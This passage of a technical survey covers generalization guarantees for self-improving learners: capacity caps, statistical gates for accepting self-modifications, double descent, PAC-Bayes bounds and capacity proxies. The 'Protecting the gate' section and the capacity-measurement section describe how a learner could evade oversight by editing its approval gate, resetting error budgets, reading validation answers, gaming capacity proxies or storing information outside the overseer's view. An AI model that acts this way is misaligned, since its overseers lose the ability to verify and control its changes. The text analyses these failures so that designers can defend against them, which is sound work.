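| K = 1,000 | 0.32 | 63 points | 40 million |
| No cap, 1,000 fixed candidates | 0.02 | 5 points | 212,000 |

With K = 100 and 10,000 cases, the rule accepts a change only if it lowers the error on the same validation set by more than 20 percentage points, so a learner that starts at chance can make at most two changes. The rule would usually reject the polynomial learner's one good change, from degree 1 to degree 3, which lowers its true risk by 20 points. A cap of K = 4, just enough for degree 3, would let that change through. A lower cap lets the rule detect smaller improvements, as long as the cap still allows the good hypotheses.

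The first version suggested raising the cap with the square root of the amount of data, which would give K = 100 for 10,000 cases. The error radius then shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so accepting one-point gains takes about 1.6 billion cases. The revised version adds that a rising cap gives a separate guarantee for each sample size, not one guarantee for a fixed class.

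The last row needs no cap. By Hoeffding's inequality, if 1,000 rules are fixed in advance and tested on n cases, the chance that any of them has a measured error more than t away from its true error is at most 1,000 × 2e^(−2nt²). This bound is about 5% for t = 0.023 and n = 10,000, whether the rules are short formulas or very large networks.

The cap lets the learner reuse data. A self-improving learner doesn't fix its candidates in advance, but uses each one's score to design the next. The bound for a capped class covers every rule in the class at once, so the learner can test as many candidates as it likes on the same cases, even if each depends on earlier results. Covering the whole class makes the bound loose. With the same radius of 0.10, the overseer could have tested about 10^88 candidates fixed in advance. The bound also no longer holds if anyone adjusts the cap or the margin after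 seeing validation results.

### Fresh data instead of a cap

A learner can also test each new candidate on cases that played no part in its design. Wu and colleagues do this by modifying the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. They replace the proof with a statistical test. The learner first freezes a candidate and reserves part of a total error budget δ for the attempt. It then compares the candidate with the current version on newly drawn cases, and adopts the candidate only if the result would be unlikely if the change brought no improvement.

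The kth attempt can have an allowed error probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities add up to δ over an unlimited run. The chance that the learner ever accepts a change that is not an improvement is then at most δ. This bound holds for candidates of any capacity, even if they depend on everything that happened before.

This test needs new data for every attempt. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simple version of it. With δ = 0.05, a 90% chance of accepting a real one-point gain takes about 240,000 cases at the first attempt and 630,000 at the thousandth. Thirteen attempts use more than the 4.1 million cases that the two-gate rule with K = 100 needs for any number of attempts. A cap can therefore save data for a small learner that tries many changes. If K were a billion, as it easily could be for a large neural network, the two-gate rule would need 40 trillion cases, and fresh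 tests would need far fewer.

Wu and colleagues tried their method on a small numerical task, in which a program repeatedly adjusts how finely it divides up an integral. When the program adopted any change that looked good on eight cases, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one harmful change. When changes also had to be confirmed on new cases, no run included a harmful change, but the program needed about nine times as many evaluations. A flat 5% test at each attempt also had no failures and used fewer evaluations, so this experiment is stronger evidence for confirming changes on new cases than for the lifetime budget.

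The statistical gate in *PACE* (2026), a method for deciding when to adopt a new version of an agent, limits the error rate for each decision but not for the whole run. It tests each candidate against the current version on a reused development set. At a limit of 5%, an agent that proposed 100 useless changes could accept five of them on average.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits changes in performance rather than capacity. The agent keeps the same language model and edits the prompts, code and tools around it. The rule for accepting edits is also called "Two-Gate", but its gates are different: the agent must improve enough on tasks it used to fail, and its performance on tasks it used to pass must stay about the same. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time, and the rule allows an average change of 5 points on the other 70%.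 That change could lower the overall score by 3.5 points, so improvement on the failed tasks must raise it by more than that, plus an allowance for measurement error.

This rule eventually stops the agent from improving. With the same 5-point allowance, it rejects every change to an agent that rarely fails and already earns more than about 95% of the possible reward, because the remaining gains are smaller than the losses the rule has to allow for. Cai and colleagues show that a test that uses evidence about each candidate's actual losses can approve some changes beyond that point.

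### Does growth ruin a learner?

Wang and colleagues also prove that a learner can destroy its own guarantee through a series of changes that each raise its utility. The proof assumes that the learner can always move to a richer class without worsening its fit, and that its utility includes a bonus for capacity itself. The learner can then prove that each expansion raises its utility, and its VC dimension grows without bound.

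This proof fails without the bonus. A learner rewarded only for its fit to a fixed sample gains nothing by expanding once the fit is perfect, which is why the polynomial learner stopped at degree 7. On m points, a polynomial of degree m − 1 can match any labels, so such a learner never needs a VC dimension above m. Wang and colleagues correctly reply that the boundary theorem doesn't depend on the bonus. If capacity can grow as fast as the data, the reachable class over all sample sizes is still infinite, and there is no uniform guarantee. But a designer can avoid runaway growth on a fixed sample just by not rewarding capacity.

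The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every source of data, so a learner without that guarantee may still do well on the source it has. Wang and colleagues answer that risk builds up over many edits even if a single large network generalizes well, and their capped learners did better in small experiments, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

A complexity penalty offers a way around the theorem. Under structural risk minimization, the learner can keep a nonuniform guarantee even when the reachable class has infinite VC dimension, though it loses the uniform guarantee. The first version of the paper therefore overstated the need for capacity bounds by presenting them as the only alternative to having no learning guarantee.

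### Data that the learner influences

An open-ended learner that produces its own tasks violates the assumption that cases are drawn independently from one fixed source. A deployed agent may also violate it by changing what people ask the agent to do. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses deployed agents, where an accepted edit changes the distribution on which the agent is judged. Its gate corrects each measured gain for this shift and rejects the edit when the result is uncertain. Wu and colleagues say that the safety of the combined system remains unproved.

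If the source changes slowly, some of the guarantee still holds. Cai and colleagues subtract the total drift from the total guaranteed gain. The drift at each update is the largest change in the probability of any set of tasks. If each of ten updates has a drift of 2%, the total could cancel up to 20 points of improvement. A learner that keeps moving to new kinds of task may soon have no guaranteed improvement.

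Another kind of guarantee doesn't need independent data. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, studies a learner that answers a series of questions and is told the correct answer after each. An adversary may choose each question based on the learner's past answers, but one fixed rule must determine all the correct answers. Lu proves that the learner can keep its total mistakes within a finite limit, which depends on the correct rule, exactly when the hypothesis class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner for that class.

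The method runs one learner for each class in the list. At every question, it follows the learner with the lowest total of past mistakes plus position in the list. If the correct rule is in the kth class, and that class has Littlestone dimension d, that class's learner never has a total above d + k. The method therefore never follows a learner whose total is above d + k, which rules out every learner past position d + k. It makes at most (d + k)² mistakes, however long it runs.

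So a non-uniform guarantee can still be useful even when the data are not independent. But it gives an overseer little to act on, because nobody knows k in advance and a long run without mistakes doesn't prove that the learner has made its last one.

### Protecting the gate

Each of these rules fails if the learner can change it. The two-gate learner could raise the cap, lower the margin or read the validation answers. A learner with a lifetime error budget could reset its count of attempts and use the budget again. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to cases where the learner can't edit the approval procedure, or where every edit it can make preserves the same cap.

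Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the statistical test's code, the error budget record and access to the test data in a protected layer that no candidate can bypass or rewrite. Any change to that layer needs its own argument, not just approval under the old test. They note that this allows self-modification within a boundary but not unrestricted rewriting of the verifier.

Practical work on agents offers similar advice. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping evaluators, audit logs and permission limits strictly outside the part of the program the agent can edit. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model edits the software around it, while the model, the evaluator and the benchmark stay fixed. The paper acknowledges that this is not open-ended self-improvement. Designs that also let the agent edit the mechanism that generates improvements need an especially clear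 separation between proposing a change and approving it.

No bound on VC dimension can show that such a boundary will hold, because a learner with a small hypothesis class may still have permission to write to the file that contains its cap. The theorems assume that the gate stays intact, which depends on access control.

### Accepting improvements forever

Even an intact gate makes mistakes, and they can add up over a long run. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk bounded while it accepts improvements forever. This gate judges whether a change is safe, not whether it lowers an error rate. At step n, it accepts an unsafe change with probability u_n and a safe one with probability s_n. Bounded risk means the sum of the u_n is finite, and endless improvement requires the sum of the s_n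 to be infinite.

Scrivens proves that no gate which classifies changes by their observable features can meet both conditions if safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features and u_n falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. Because the two kinds of change look alike, a gate that lets through very few unsafe ones must also reject most safe ones. The precise relation is

s_n ≤ C · u_n^β,

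where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. If the features of the two kinds follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, one valid choice is C = e and β = 2/3. With u_n = 1/n², the bound on s_n is then e/n^(4/3), and the sum over all steps is less than 10.

Suppose a run lasts a million steps and the u_n may add up to at most 1. The best policy is to accept unsafe changes at a rate of one in a million at every step. With the same bell curves, the gate accepts at most 87 safe changes in a million. The ceiling is about 33 for a run of 10,000 steps and 9 for a run of 100. For three physical systems, Scrivens reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, which would bring the ceiling for a million steps below two.

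The result can fail if u_n falls more slowly, for instance like 1/(n ln² n). Its sum is still finite, but the best classifier can in principle keep accepting safe changes forever. The theorem also assumes that parameters vary continuously, so it may not apply directly to agents that edit code or prompts. A classifier may also succeed if the designer restricts changes beforehand so that safe and unsafe ones no longer overlap.

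The most important assumption is that the gate's evidence about each change never gets better. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for tests with a fixed lifetime error budget, showing that the expected number of acceptances is finite if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from one attempt can favour a change. But they stress that bounded lifetime risk doesn't by itself mean improvement must end, because a gate can collect more evidence over time. In the earlier example of one-point gains, the test needs about 240,000 cases at the first attempt and just under a million at the millionth.

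A fixed score out of 100 allows at most 100 one-point gains. A learner that improves such a score forever must make ever smaller gains, and halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to confirm it. Evaluation then limits further improvement, as Cai and colleagues also find for agents close to the maximum reward.

Scrivens proposes replacing classification with proof. The overseer starts from a system verified as safe by some margin and finds a limit on how much the system's behaviour can change per unit of change in its parameters. Dividing the margin by this limit gives a radius, and the gate accepts any version whose parameters lie within that radius of the verified system. If the limit is correct, the gate never accepts an unsafe version.

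In a test on the language model GPT-2, the only safety criterion was that perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, stay below twice its starting value. All 50 altered versions inside the chosen radius met it, but Scrivens had estimated the limit on behaviour change, not proved it. With a proved limit, the radius for a network the size of a 7-billion-parameter model was about two training steps.

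Such a gate can accept changes forever, but the system never moves further from its starting point than the radius allows. It can go further only after someone verifies a new starting point. The radius also limits the reachable class by keeping the system close to one that has passed a safety check, but the rules within the radius could still have a high VC dimension.

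## Experiments on networks with more parameters than data

Many large neural networks can fit arbitrary labels on their whole training set, so they have no useful uniform guarantee even before they modify themselves. Such networks often do well on new cases, although classical theory implies that their low training error is no evidence of low error elsewhere. Experiments since 2016 have shown how this can happen, and they cast doubt on whether the size of a hypothesis class is the right thing to cap.

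### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorizing.

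All four networks in the table fitted at least 99% of the training labels in both runs without regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters).

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |
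| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 10.61% |

Training on the random labels took only slightly longer than training on the real ones. Since the networks fit labels picked at random, they can presumably fit nearly every labelling of the 50,000 pictures.

Inception's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 14 points on the real labels and by 90 points on the random ones. The hypothesis class was the same in both runs. A bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples must hold for both runs, so it must be at least 90 points and can't explain why the gap on real labels was only 14.

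*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also counts against the view that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. If that part were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small whatever the labels, so training on random labels would have ended with a high training error.

Regularization doesn't account for the results either. Adding a penalty on large parameters raised Inception's test accuracy by 0.3 points, and training on randomly cropped pictures raised it by 3.6. On ImageNet, with over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of random labels without regularization and about 90% with it. The one exception was AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with the parameter penalty.

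In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels. The networks again fitted all the training labels, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So they were both learning the real pattern and memorizing the exceptions. The degree-15 polynomial earlier behaved similarly, as it was right on most of the line and wrong near the flipped points.

### Double descent

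In the classical account, test error falls and then rises as the hypothesis class gets richer. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extends this curve to even richer classes. The experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits and a model that computes a weighted sum of N random features of each picture, so training sets only the N weights. When many sets of weights fit the data exactly, the learner picks the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

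The test error fell, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough features to fit every digit. At the peak it classified digits no better than chance. With more features the error fell again, dropped below its earlier minimum, and was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. Belkin and colleagues called this pattern double descent. They saw a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a two-layer network on 4,000 digits in ten classes. This network could fit the data once it had about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units.

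Adding features enlarges the hypothesis class, but it can also lead the learner to pick a less extreme rule. For instance, a learner might have one training example, whose correct value is 1, and one feature, which equals 0.1 on that example. To fit it, the learner needs a coefficient of 10, so it predicts 10 on a new case where the feature equals 1. If a second feature is added that equals 1 on the training example, the smallest coefficients that fit are about 0.1 and 0.99, and the prediction on a new case where both features equal 1 is about 1.09.

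Choosing the smallest coefficients is essential, because coefficients of 1,000 and −99 fit the same example just as well but predict 901 on the new case. A preference for some of the rules that fit the data over others is called an inductive bias. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for linear models, ordinary gradient descent already leads to a solution with a small norm.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the whole curve for a linear regression. In their example the correct value is a weighted sum of 100 independent features plus a little noise. The signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.04, so a learner that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 1.04. The learner sees 40 examples and uses p randomly chosen features. For p up to 38, its expected error is

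(1.04 − p/100) · 39/(39 − p).

The first factor is the variance of the noise and the missing features. The second is the amount by which the learner magnifies this variance as it runs out of spare examples. From p = 42 onwards, many coefficients fit exactly, the learner takes the smallest, and the formula simplifies to

0.24 + 25.2/(p − 41).

| Features used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
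| 20 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 3.21 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

With a cap of 60 or fewer features, this learner would never do better than always predicting zero. The worst cap is close to the number of examples.

A small class can be much better than a large one, but only when the designer knows which features matter. Suppose the squared weights fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the learner adds the most important features first. The error is then lowest with 14 features, at about 0.12, while using all 100 still gives 0.67.

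More data can also increase the error. With 50 random features, the formula gives an error of 1.2 for 20 examples and 26 for 48 examples, because the extra examples bring the learner to the peak in error. With 200 examples, the error falls to 0.72. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) recounts that Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated double descent in modern deep networks that year, including cases where more data raised the test error.

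But the peak is easy to avoid. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) summarizes Nakkiran's finding that double descent is most prominent with noisy labels and weaker when training stops early. In linear regression, the right amount of regularization removes it. This may be why, as *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes, double descent generally does not appear when developers scale up language models. There can also be more than one peak. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) cites later work that found curves with any number of them.

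These results don't show that larger networks are always better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the second descent to extra parameters combined with a benign rule for choosing among the solutions. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures the complexity a network uses on its training examples separately from the complexity it uses on unseen ones, and finds that bigger networks don't necessarily learn more complex functions for the unseen ones. Measured this way, the old U-shaped curve and double descent no longer conflict.

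### Why narrowing the class may not be enough

After the random-label experiments, many theorists tried to make uniform bounds work by applying them only to networks that training is likely to produce, such as those whose weights stay close to their initial values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested such bounds on five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits. They trained each network until it classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a wide margin.

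With m examples, the test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by more than 60% but made the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds grew because they depend on the size of the weights, which grew with the amount of data. This happened when the network updated its weights after every example. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

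They then proved that, for some learners, narrowing the class of rules cannot make a uniform bound useful. In their examples, gradient descent always finds a rule with a true risk of at most some small ε. Even if the class contains only rules that gradient descent picks, a two-sided uniform bound over that class is at least 1 − ε, which makes it nearly uninformative.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose there are ten million equally likely inputs, and for every set of 10,000 of them the class contains a rule that is wrong on exactly that set. Every rule has a true risk of 0.1%, so a learner can pick any of them and do very well. But whichever 10,000 cases an overseer draws, some rule is wrong on all of them. A uniform guarantee has to cover that rule, so it can't bound the gap below 99.9 points. The class has a VC dimension of 10,000, so a cap of 100 would exclude it even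 though every rule in it performs well.

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that real networks are somewhat similar, with decision boundaries that are simple overall but have microscopic irregularities that vary with the training set. They proved their result for constructed examples and left open whether uniform bounds still work for networks trained with explicit regularization.

### A soft preference for simple rules

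*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still found no satisfactory explanation of why networks with more parameters than data generalize. Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), argues that much of the mystery comes from using the wrong theory. Designers usually prevent overfitting by shrinking the class of rules a learner can choose from. Wilson proposes keeping the class as flexible as possible and giving the learner a preference for simple rules, strong enough to decide between rules that fit the data equally well but weak enough for the data to outweigh. He calls this a soft inductive bias.

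His main example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that weighs more heavily on higher powers of x. The penalty is the sum of γ^j · w_j², where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 10 and two data points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), x and x^10 both fit, but their penalties are 10 and ten billion. However high the permitted degree, the fit with the lowest penalty is close to 0.9x + 0.09x² + 0.009x³ + …, which is nearly a straight line.

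Wilson fitted three polynomials to three problems of varying difficulty: one of degree 2, one of degree 15, and one of degree 15 with this kind of penalty. The penalized polynomial matched or outperformed the others on every problem and with every amount of data. A penalized polynomial of degree 150 could also fit pure noise exactly and still describe structured data reasonably well. The networks in the random-label experiments behave the same way, but polynomials are well understood. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method that can be equivalent to a network of infinite width, reproduced the results for partly random labels on CIFAR-10.

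Some tasks have answers that stay the same when the input rotates. A designer can build this symmetry into a network as a hard constraint or give the network a soft preference for it. Wilson reports that the soft preference often worked as well as the hard constraint, and significantly better when the data had only an approximate symmetry or none.

Nobody explicitly specifies a large network's preference for simple solutions, so it must come from the architecture, the training method or the network's size. Wilson thinks size contributes. Adding parameters increases the number of solutions that overfit, but it may increase the number of simple solutions even more, making training more likely to find a simple one. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) supports this with a count of the directions in parameter space that the data determine. Among networks with almost no training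 error, those with fewer such directions did better on new data.

Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. Zhang and colleagues pointed to gradient descent as a source of implicit regularization. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit the data, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. If these results hold, gradient descent helps but isn't necessary for generalization. Wilson acknowledges that why larger networks tend toward simpler solutions is still an open question.

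### Bounds for the rule that training found

The description-length bound from earlier penalizes each rule according to its own length in bits, so it needs no limit on the size of the class. To apply it to a network, the designer trains the network, measures its training error, compresses it, and puts the error and the compressed file size into the formula. The file can omit the architecture and the training code if the designer fixed them before seeing the data.

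Unlike class-based bounds, this bound can differ between a network fitted to random labels and one trained on real labels. A file that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories needs about 166,000 bits, since there is no shorter way to record them. With 50,000 examples, this puts the slack above 1, so the bound correctly gives no assurance. A network trained on real labels may compress much further, which can make the bound informative.

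However, the network has to be compressed a great deal. Inception's 1.6 million parameters take up 53 million bits at 32 bits each. Even with no training errors on 50,000 examples, the simple version of the bound guarantees an error of at most 16.6% only if the compressed network fits in about 4,000 bits.

PAC-Bayes bounds lower the price by scoring a whole collection of rules. The designer fixes a probability distribution P over rules before seeing the data. After training, the learner may choose any other distribution Q, for instance one centred on the trained network. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

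average true risk ≤ average empirical risk + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)),

where both averages are over rules drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If Q is a single rule, this term is ln(1/P), and the bound is almost the same as the one for description length.

Suppose a rule takes 10,000 bits to write down, but 9,000 of them can take any value without affecting the error. Q can then be uniform over all the variants, and KL(Q‖P) is only 1,000 bits. With 10,000 examples, the slack falls from 0.59 to 0.19. So the bound is tighter for a network whose parameters can change without increasing its error, however many parameters it has.

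Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used bounds of this type in 2022 to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues' unregularized Inception network had a measured test error of 14.25%. In an earlier study, Dziugaite and Roy obtained informative bounds for networks trained on real digit labels and useless ones for networks trained on noisy labels, as a good measure should.

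Wilson also cites informative bounds by Lotfi and colleagues (2024) and Finzi and colleagues (2025) for language models with billions of parameters. Informative bounds are easier to get for language models than for image classifiers, because language models often have more training data than parameters. A model with a billion parameters stored at four bits each takes up four billion bits, and the simple bound needs about 140 billion examples to bring the slack down to 0.1. That number is feasible if every token, or piece of a word, counts as an example. However, the tokens in a text are not independent, so Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues had to adapt the method. Some of these newer bounds get tighter as the network grows, unlike many older ones, because larger models can be easier to compress.

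These results don't contradict those of Nagarajan and Kolter, who showed that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly useless in their constructed examples. In the simplified case above, naming the 10,000 inputs on which a rule is wrong takes about 114,000 bits, far too many for the bound to be useful with 10,000 examples. The bound would work well for a nearby rule that makes no errors, which has no exceptions to list. Some bounds for networks similarly apply to a compressed version of the network instead of the original. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the recent bounds for billion-parameter models don't depend on this substitution.

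### What a cap on size would select

The complexity of the rule the learner found, and of the preferences that led to it, therefore predicts performance on new cases. The size of the hypothesis class is a poor measure of either, so capping it limits the wrong quantity for a network of fixed design.

Among the networks Zhang and colleagues tested, a cap of 1.3 million parameters would exclude Inception, whose training and test accuracy differ by 14 points, but allow the plain network with one hidden layer, where they differ by 49 points.

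A cap strict enough to restore a uniform guarantee would exclude all of these networks. Wang and colleagues showed that the capacity of a common type of network with W parameters is at most a constant times W log W. If the constants in this bound and in the square-root cap from the first version of their paper are both set to 1, a network trained on 50,000 examples could have only about 55 parameters. Even a single unit connected to every value of a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,073 parameters.

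The classical theorems still apply to anyone who needs a guarantee, before training starts, that holds for every possible source of data. An overseer who can wait until training ends can instead evaluate the learned rule itself, by its compressed size or its performance on fresh data.

### Do many expansions add up?

Wang and colleagues reply that risk builds up over many edits, and that an agent which expands its capacity hundreds of times runs a risk "that no implicit bias can rescue". This is too strong as a general claim, since the regression above is a counterexample. A learner that starts with no features and adds them one at a time makes 100 expansions, and its error ends at 0.67, down from 1.04. The order of the additions doesn't affect the final error, because the learner ends up with all the features. But the error is enormous partway through, so it matters very much where the learner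 stops.

The description-length bound gives another way to check the claim. Suppose a learner makes 300 expansions, each chosen from 16 options that a fixed program generates. Recording the choices takes 1,200 bits. Those bits alone would add a slack of about 0.09 with 50,000 examples, or 0.02 with a million. The total also has to include the bits for the final rule within the final class. Risk does accumulate in this calculation, but only with the square root of the number of expansions, and more data reduces it. If the agent instead writes 10,000 bits of new code at every step, the record comes to three million bits, and reducing the slack to 0.1 takes about 100 million examples.

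The reply holds only if the final rule becomes harder to describe at least as fast as the learner gathers data. This could happen if the learner accepts every edit that improves its fit, with no penalty for length, or if its edits damage the preference for simple rules. In a fixed network, that preference comes from the architecture and the training procedure, both of which a self-modifying learner can change. In the example with two features, a learner that stopped choosing the smallest coefficients could go from predicting 1.09 to predicting 901 without any change in the size of its hypothesis class. A cap on capacity would not prevent this, but a rule that protects the training procedure might.

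The harm would also have to go unnoticed, since testing the final system on enough fresh cases would reveal it. Accumulation is therefore most dangerous when the learner keeps judging its edits on the same data.

Wang and colleagues support their reply with a simulation in which a learner raises the degree of a polynomial classifier. They ran it with five random seeds, using 150 training points, 60 validation points and 1,000 test points. A learner that accepted any expansion that didn't raise its training loss ended with a test loss of 0.409, while one that followed the two-gate rule ended at 0.350. Since 35% of the labels were flipped, 0.350 is about as low as any rule could get.

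This shows that unchecked growth can do harm, but it hardly tests the claim about hundreds of edits. The maximum degree was 30, so a learner that raised its degree one step at a time could expand at most 30 times. A polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has only 31 coefficients, far fewer than the 150 training points, so such a learner would never reach the range where large networks recover.

It is also unclear whether the cap made any difference. The cap was 31, which is the VC dimension of one-variable polynomials of degree 30, so for such polynomials it would never have blocked an edit. Only the validation gate would have done so. The gate required the error on the 60 validation points to fall by at least 15 percentage points, and this figure depends on setting the constant in the bound to 0.1. With a constant of 1, the required gain would be above 100 points, and the learner could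 never have changed.

In their other simulation, Wang and colleagues kept the hypothesis class fixed and compared short training with long training. Long training left a larger gap between training and test loss, but the simulation did not test the effect of expanding the class.

A proper test would let a large network expand itself several hundred times under each of four conditions: every combination of with or without a capacity cap and with or without fresh validation data. If the gap between measured and true error kept growing in the uncapped runs even with fresh data, that would support the reply. If fresh data alone kept the gap small, the cap would be unnecessary for this purpose. Recording the compressed size of every version would also help, since a steady rise relative to the amount of data would be an early sign that the preference for simple rules was failing.

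## Measurements of capacity in trained networks

Nobody can read the VC dimension of a large network off its weights. An overseer who wants to enforce a cap therefore needs a capacity proxy, a quantity that someone can compute or count and that stands in for capacity. A good proxy has to pass four tests:

- **Upper bound.** The true capacity never exceeds the reading. Wang and colleagues make this an explicit assumption of their theory.
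- **Scale.** The overseer can compute the reading for a network with billions of parameters, preferably before each change takes effect.
- **Combination.** When a system joins a network to a memory or a tool, the readings for the parts give a valid reading for the whole.
- **Resistance to gaming.** The learner can't lower the reading while keeping its capacity.

Some capacity measures describe all the rules a network could learn, while others describe only the rule it has learned. The difference matters because the size of the hypothesis class is a poor predictor of how well a large network generalizes.

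### Parameters and depth

The easiest thing to count is parameters. Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For these networks, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension possible with W parameters and L layers lies between

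c · W L log(W/L) and C · W L log W,

where c and C are constants.

A deeper network can hold more labels in the same number of weights because it can extract more digits from each weight. In the networks that Bartlett and colleagues construct for the lower bound, the binary digits of the weights store the labels. A weight of 0.101 in binary, for example, can store "yes", "no", "yes". The first layer selects the right weight for the input, and the later layers extract its digits until they reach the label for that input.

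For a network with a billion parameters and 50 layers, the upper formula gives a VC dimension of about 10¹², ignoring the constant. At that capacity, an error radius of 0.1 requires about 10¹⁴ examples, with the constant in the classical bound set to 1. With a million examples, the same radius requires a VC dimension of at most about 10,000, which a five-layer network reaches with about 340 parameters. A cap low enough to give a useful guarantee would therefore rule out every modern language model.

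In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues suggest a different proxy for ReLU networks, c · W log W, which omits depth. Bartlett and colleagues list this as the correct growth rate for units whose output jumps between fixed values. For ReLUs, no value of c makes it an upper bound at every depth, and for a network with 50 layers it could be too low by a factor of about 50. A learner could exploit this by arranging fewer parameters in more layers, which would lower the proxy without necessarily lowering the capacity. The earlier estimate that a cap for 50,000 examples would allow about 55 parameters used this formula, so including depth would allow even fewer.

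The correct formula applies to units whose output is piecewise linear. It doesn't cover most language models, because their attention layers use exponentials and need separate bounds.

Parameter counts also fail the combination test. The class of rules based on sin(αx) has one parameter and infinite VC dimension, so a small network that can call a sine function with a frequency of its choice may gain unlimited capacity. Counting the functions in a tool-using agent's library, as Wang and colleagues suggest, has a similar problem, because a library with a single function can express any program if that function runs arbitrary code.

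### Counting stored bits

The theorem on ReLU networks allows weights with unlimited precision. On a computer, a weight often has 16 bits, so W such weights can take at most 2^(16W) different settings. Shattering K points requires at least 2^K different rules, so the VC dimension of any fixed architecture is at most 16W, with no unknown constant. For a billion parameters, this bound is 1.6 × 10¹⁰, about 60 times lower than the figure from the depth formula.

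The same argument covers a whole system. If the overseer counts every bit that the learner can change, including weights, code and saved notes, and fixes everything else beforehand, the total is an upper bound on the capacity of the reachable class. The learner can exceed this bound only by storing information somewhere the overseer doesn't look, such as a web page. But for a large network, the total is still too high to give a tight guarantee with most datasets.

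Networks store much less than this in practice. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small GPT-style models can store by training them on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a full sequence carried 704. As with random labels, a model can predict such sequences only by memorizing them.

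After training, Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits it would take to write down the same sequences using the model's predictions. A token that the model gives a probability of one half, for example, takes one bit instead of 11. The total number of bits saved is the number the model has memorized. They repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets until this total stopped growing.

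Storage in a model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the amount of information in 36,000 sequences. This is 3.65 bits per parameter. Across 16 model shapes, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the bits per weight increased storage by only 9%.

These figures measure how much information training stored in the weights, which may be less than the weights could hold. Morris and colleagues call their result a lower bound on capacity because gradient descent may miss better solutions. Their theoretical ceiling is the information content of the weights, which can reach 16 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights. On the two largest datasets, one of their models stored about 18% and 45% less than its usual total, and they expected further training to close the gap. A learner that controls its own training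 could therefore produce a low capacity measurement just by training badly.

Measured capacity also varies between types of model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of transformers, using a similar method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on synthetic facts instead of random strings. Morris and colleagues' random-data experiments used models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters and a million training steps per run. Repeating the experiments on a model with billions of parameters would be expensive, and the other estimates make it risky to assume that 3.6 bits per parameter still applies.

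A cap on stored bits would do little to stop memorization of a benchmark. The answers to 1,000 yes/no questions take up 1,000 bits, which about 280 parameters could hold at 3.6 bits each.
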